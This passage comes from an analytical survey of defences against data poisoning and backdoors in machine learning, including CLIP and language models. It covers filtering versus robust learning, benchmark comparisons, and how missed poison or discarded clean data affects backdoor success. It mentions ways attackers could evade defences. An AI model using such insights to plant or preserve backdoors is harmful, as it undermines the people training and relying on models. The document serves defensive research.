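$$L(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{p\in P}\ \mathbb 1\big[h(p(x))\neq y\big]$$

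In this formula, h is the model, S is a set of labelled emails, and P is the set of changes the attacker might make, including no change at all. To achieve a low robust loss on a clean spam email, the model must label it spam even with the seventeenth character added, but to do so on a poisoned email containing that character, it must label much the same text as not spam. No model can do both, so if there is enough poison, the lowest achievable robust loss stays well above zero, and the defender can infer that something is wrong. When Manoj and Blum tried this on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poison.

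They then define two tasks. In backdoor filtering, the defender must return a subset of the training data that is clean enough that training with the robust loss succeeds. In robust generalization, the defender must return a model with a low robust loss on new data.

A good filter solves the second task. Suppose there are 10,000 clean emails and 5,000 poisoned ones, a filter keeps at least 99% of the clean emails, and some model has a robust loss of at most 1% on everything the filter kept. That model makes at most 150 errors on the kept emails. Even if all 150 are on clean emails and the model also gets the 100 lost clean emails wrong, it is wrong on at most 250 of the 10,000, or 2.5%. With enough clean data, its error rate on new emails will be similar. The filter can miss some poisoned emails, as long as some model still has a low robust loss on everything it keeps. The proof covers poison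 up to a third of the whole dataset, which is an ε of 0.5.

The other direction uses a robust learner to build a filter. Roughly, a model that resists the triggers will classify the poisoned emails as spam, so the defender can discard the examples whose labels differ from its predictions. Cretu and colleagues' vote among time slices works in a similar way. Manoj and Blum's proof of this direction covers poison up to a sixth of the dataset (an ε of 0.2), and the learner must withstand twice the share of poison that the filter faces. They regard this gap as a limitation of their analysis.

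The assumptions are demanding:

- There are two classes, and some model in the family the defender uses labels every clean example correctly.
- The defender knows the full set of possible triggers, and no trigger changes an example's true label.
- The family of models is not too complex (in technical terms, its robust losses have a finite VC dimension), and there are plenty of clean data.
- The poison has wrong labels.

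The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because defenders rarely have a list of possible triggers. The fourth excludes clean-label poison, where a model's agreement with a label doesn't reveal whether the example is poisoned. The proof also ignores running time. The two tasks are equally hard for a computer only if the defender can minimize the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but may be impractical in other cases. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* cites the result as showing that robust learning on untrustworthy data is equivalent to detecting and removing the poison. Stated without the assumptions, this equivalence is far broader than what the theorems prove.

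### Tests on the same attacks

Few experiments have tested filters and robust learners against the same attacks. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues found no coherent benchmark for defences, and in 2024 they were still asking for sound guidelines for evaluating them. Most comparisons published in 2024 come from papers that propose a new attack or defence, so their authors had a stake in the result.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It proposes cleaning the training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and compares this on clean-label attacks with filters, including the neighbour-based one, and training-time defences. The latter include the run-off vote, differential privacy (which limits how much any one example can change the model) and adversarial training, which here means training on simulated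 poison. Adversarial training failed against one of the attacks, and the paper warns that it may fit the simulated attack too closely and leave the model open to others. The paper leaves testing another defence, FrieNDs, against an attack designed to beat it to future work.

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* tests its own attack, which aims to make a model misclassify one physical object however somebody photographs it. Differential privacy stopped the attack but sacrificed much of the model's accuracy. EPIc cost less accuracy but left 20% of the images of the target affected. The paper also tried three methods that it calls poison removal, although they alter every training image and delete none:

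| Change to every training image | Accuracy on ordinary images | Did it neutralize the poison? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.99% | – |
| Gaussian transformation | 91.92% | Not among those reported to |
| JPEG compression | 83.60% | Yes |
| Bit-depth reduction (fewer shades of colour) | 89.28% | Yes |

Reducing the number of shades of colour therefore stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which looks like a better trade-off than either robust method. But this result covers only one attack, and an attacker who expected the colour reduction could look for alterations that survive it.

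*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares its own defence, PUD, with spectral signatures and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. PUD can purify the data before training the model, so the three methods could be compared by how many poisoned images each caught. PUD caught the most and spectral signatures the fewest. SPECTRE did noticeably worse with 5,000 poisoned images than with 500, even though more poison gives a stronger signal. A likely reason is that each class has only 5,000 images, so if all the poison carries one label, it makes up about half of that class. Robust statistics cannot distinguish poisoned images from clean ones when there are equal numbers of each.

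The remaining test mostly concerns filters, but it shows a problem that head-to-head comparisons usually miss. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* ran existing defences against single attacks and then against several at once. Performance was erratic, and some attacks that a defence had stopped in isolation succeeded when combined with others. Fixed settings may explain part of this. If four attackers each poison 5% of the data, a method that always deletes 15% must leave at least a quarter of the poison behind. A theorem of Manoj and Blum gives a reason to worry about simultaneous attacks. They define a model's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that it could label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. If a model has a capacity of k for the inputs that triggers produce, an attacker can plant k backdoors at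 once.

These experiments don't support a general ranking of the two strategies.

### Does removal restore the model?

Premise 4 of the GIGO argument holds when a filter catches all the poison and little else, as in the check on TraceGuard that removed every poisoned example. But removing poisoned data doesn't fix a model already trained on it. The defender must retrain the model or make it unlearn the poison, and retraining a large language model from scratch could be very expensive.

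Filters also discard clean data, and may remove examples the model needs. Rare but legitimate examples can also get extreme scores, which is partly why Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to combine several rankings. Manoj and Blum cite work on the "long tail" theory, which holds that atypical examples make up a large part of real data and that a model has to memorize them to do well on new cases.

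A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a collection has 9,500 clean examples from a common dialect and 500 from a rare one, and a filter discards 95 of the common-dialect examples and 105 of the rare-dialect ones. The overall rate is only 2%, but the common dialect has lost 1% of its examples and the rare one 21%.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The tests of poison filters described here report false positives for whole datasets or classes, and none breaks them down by social group. Two results suggest that the source of the data matters. TraceGuard removed more from a poison-free collection assembled from several sources than from the others, and Baracaldo and colleagues' group test could discard every reading from an honest sensor. However, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports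 that deleting 10% of a web collection had little effect on average performance, and takes this as a sign that such collections contain many noisy and anomalous items. That average could still hide a serious loss for a small group. Deleting 5% was also enough to counter the different kinds of trigger tested, and 1% was enough for a simple patch.

Robust learning can also lose rare honest data, though less visibly. If a dataset contains 20 photographs of a rare breed of dog and the defender trains 50 models on separate parts of it, at least 30 of the models never see the breed, and the models' vote will probably get it wrong. The photographs stay in the dataset but have almost no effect. A method that limits the influence of every small group of examples limits honest groups too. This may be why the one impossibility result that the 2022 survey cites concerns attacks on a small part of the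 data, since a learner that can pick up a rule from a few honest examples can also pick one up from a few malicious examples.

Poison can also do harm after a filter removes part of it, and the share removed is a poor guide to how much harm remains. Tran and colleagues' filter missed nearly a quarter of the poison in one run, yet the backdoor all but disappeared, whereas TraceGuard missed only 9% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison and the attack worked as well as before. This fits a result by Manoj and Blum, who prove that, for a model with spare capacity, a certain number of poison examples is enough to plant a backdoor, however many clean examples there are. That number depends on the complexity of the family of models and on how reliably the backdoor must work. The remaining harm therefore depends on how many poison examples are left and whether they are still enough to plant the backdoor.

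Discarding clean data can make missed poison more harmful. The ToxicTextCLIP attack succeeded 94% of the time when researchers used the whole TraceGuard filter, which also discards some clean data, but 79% of the time when they removed only the poison it had found. The discarded clean examples may have been weakening the attack, as the clean deer images seem to have done before spectral signatures deleted them and left the poison.
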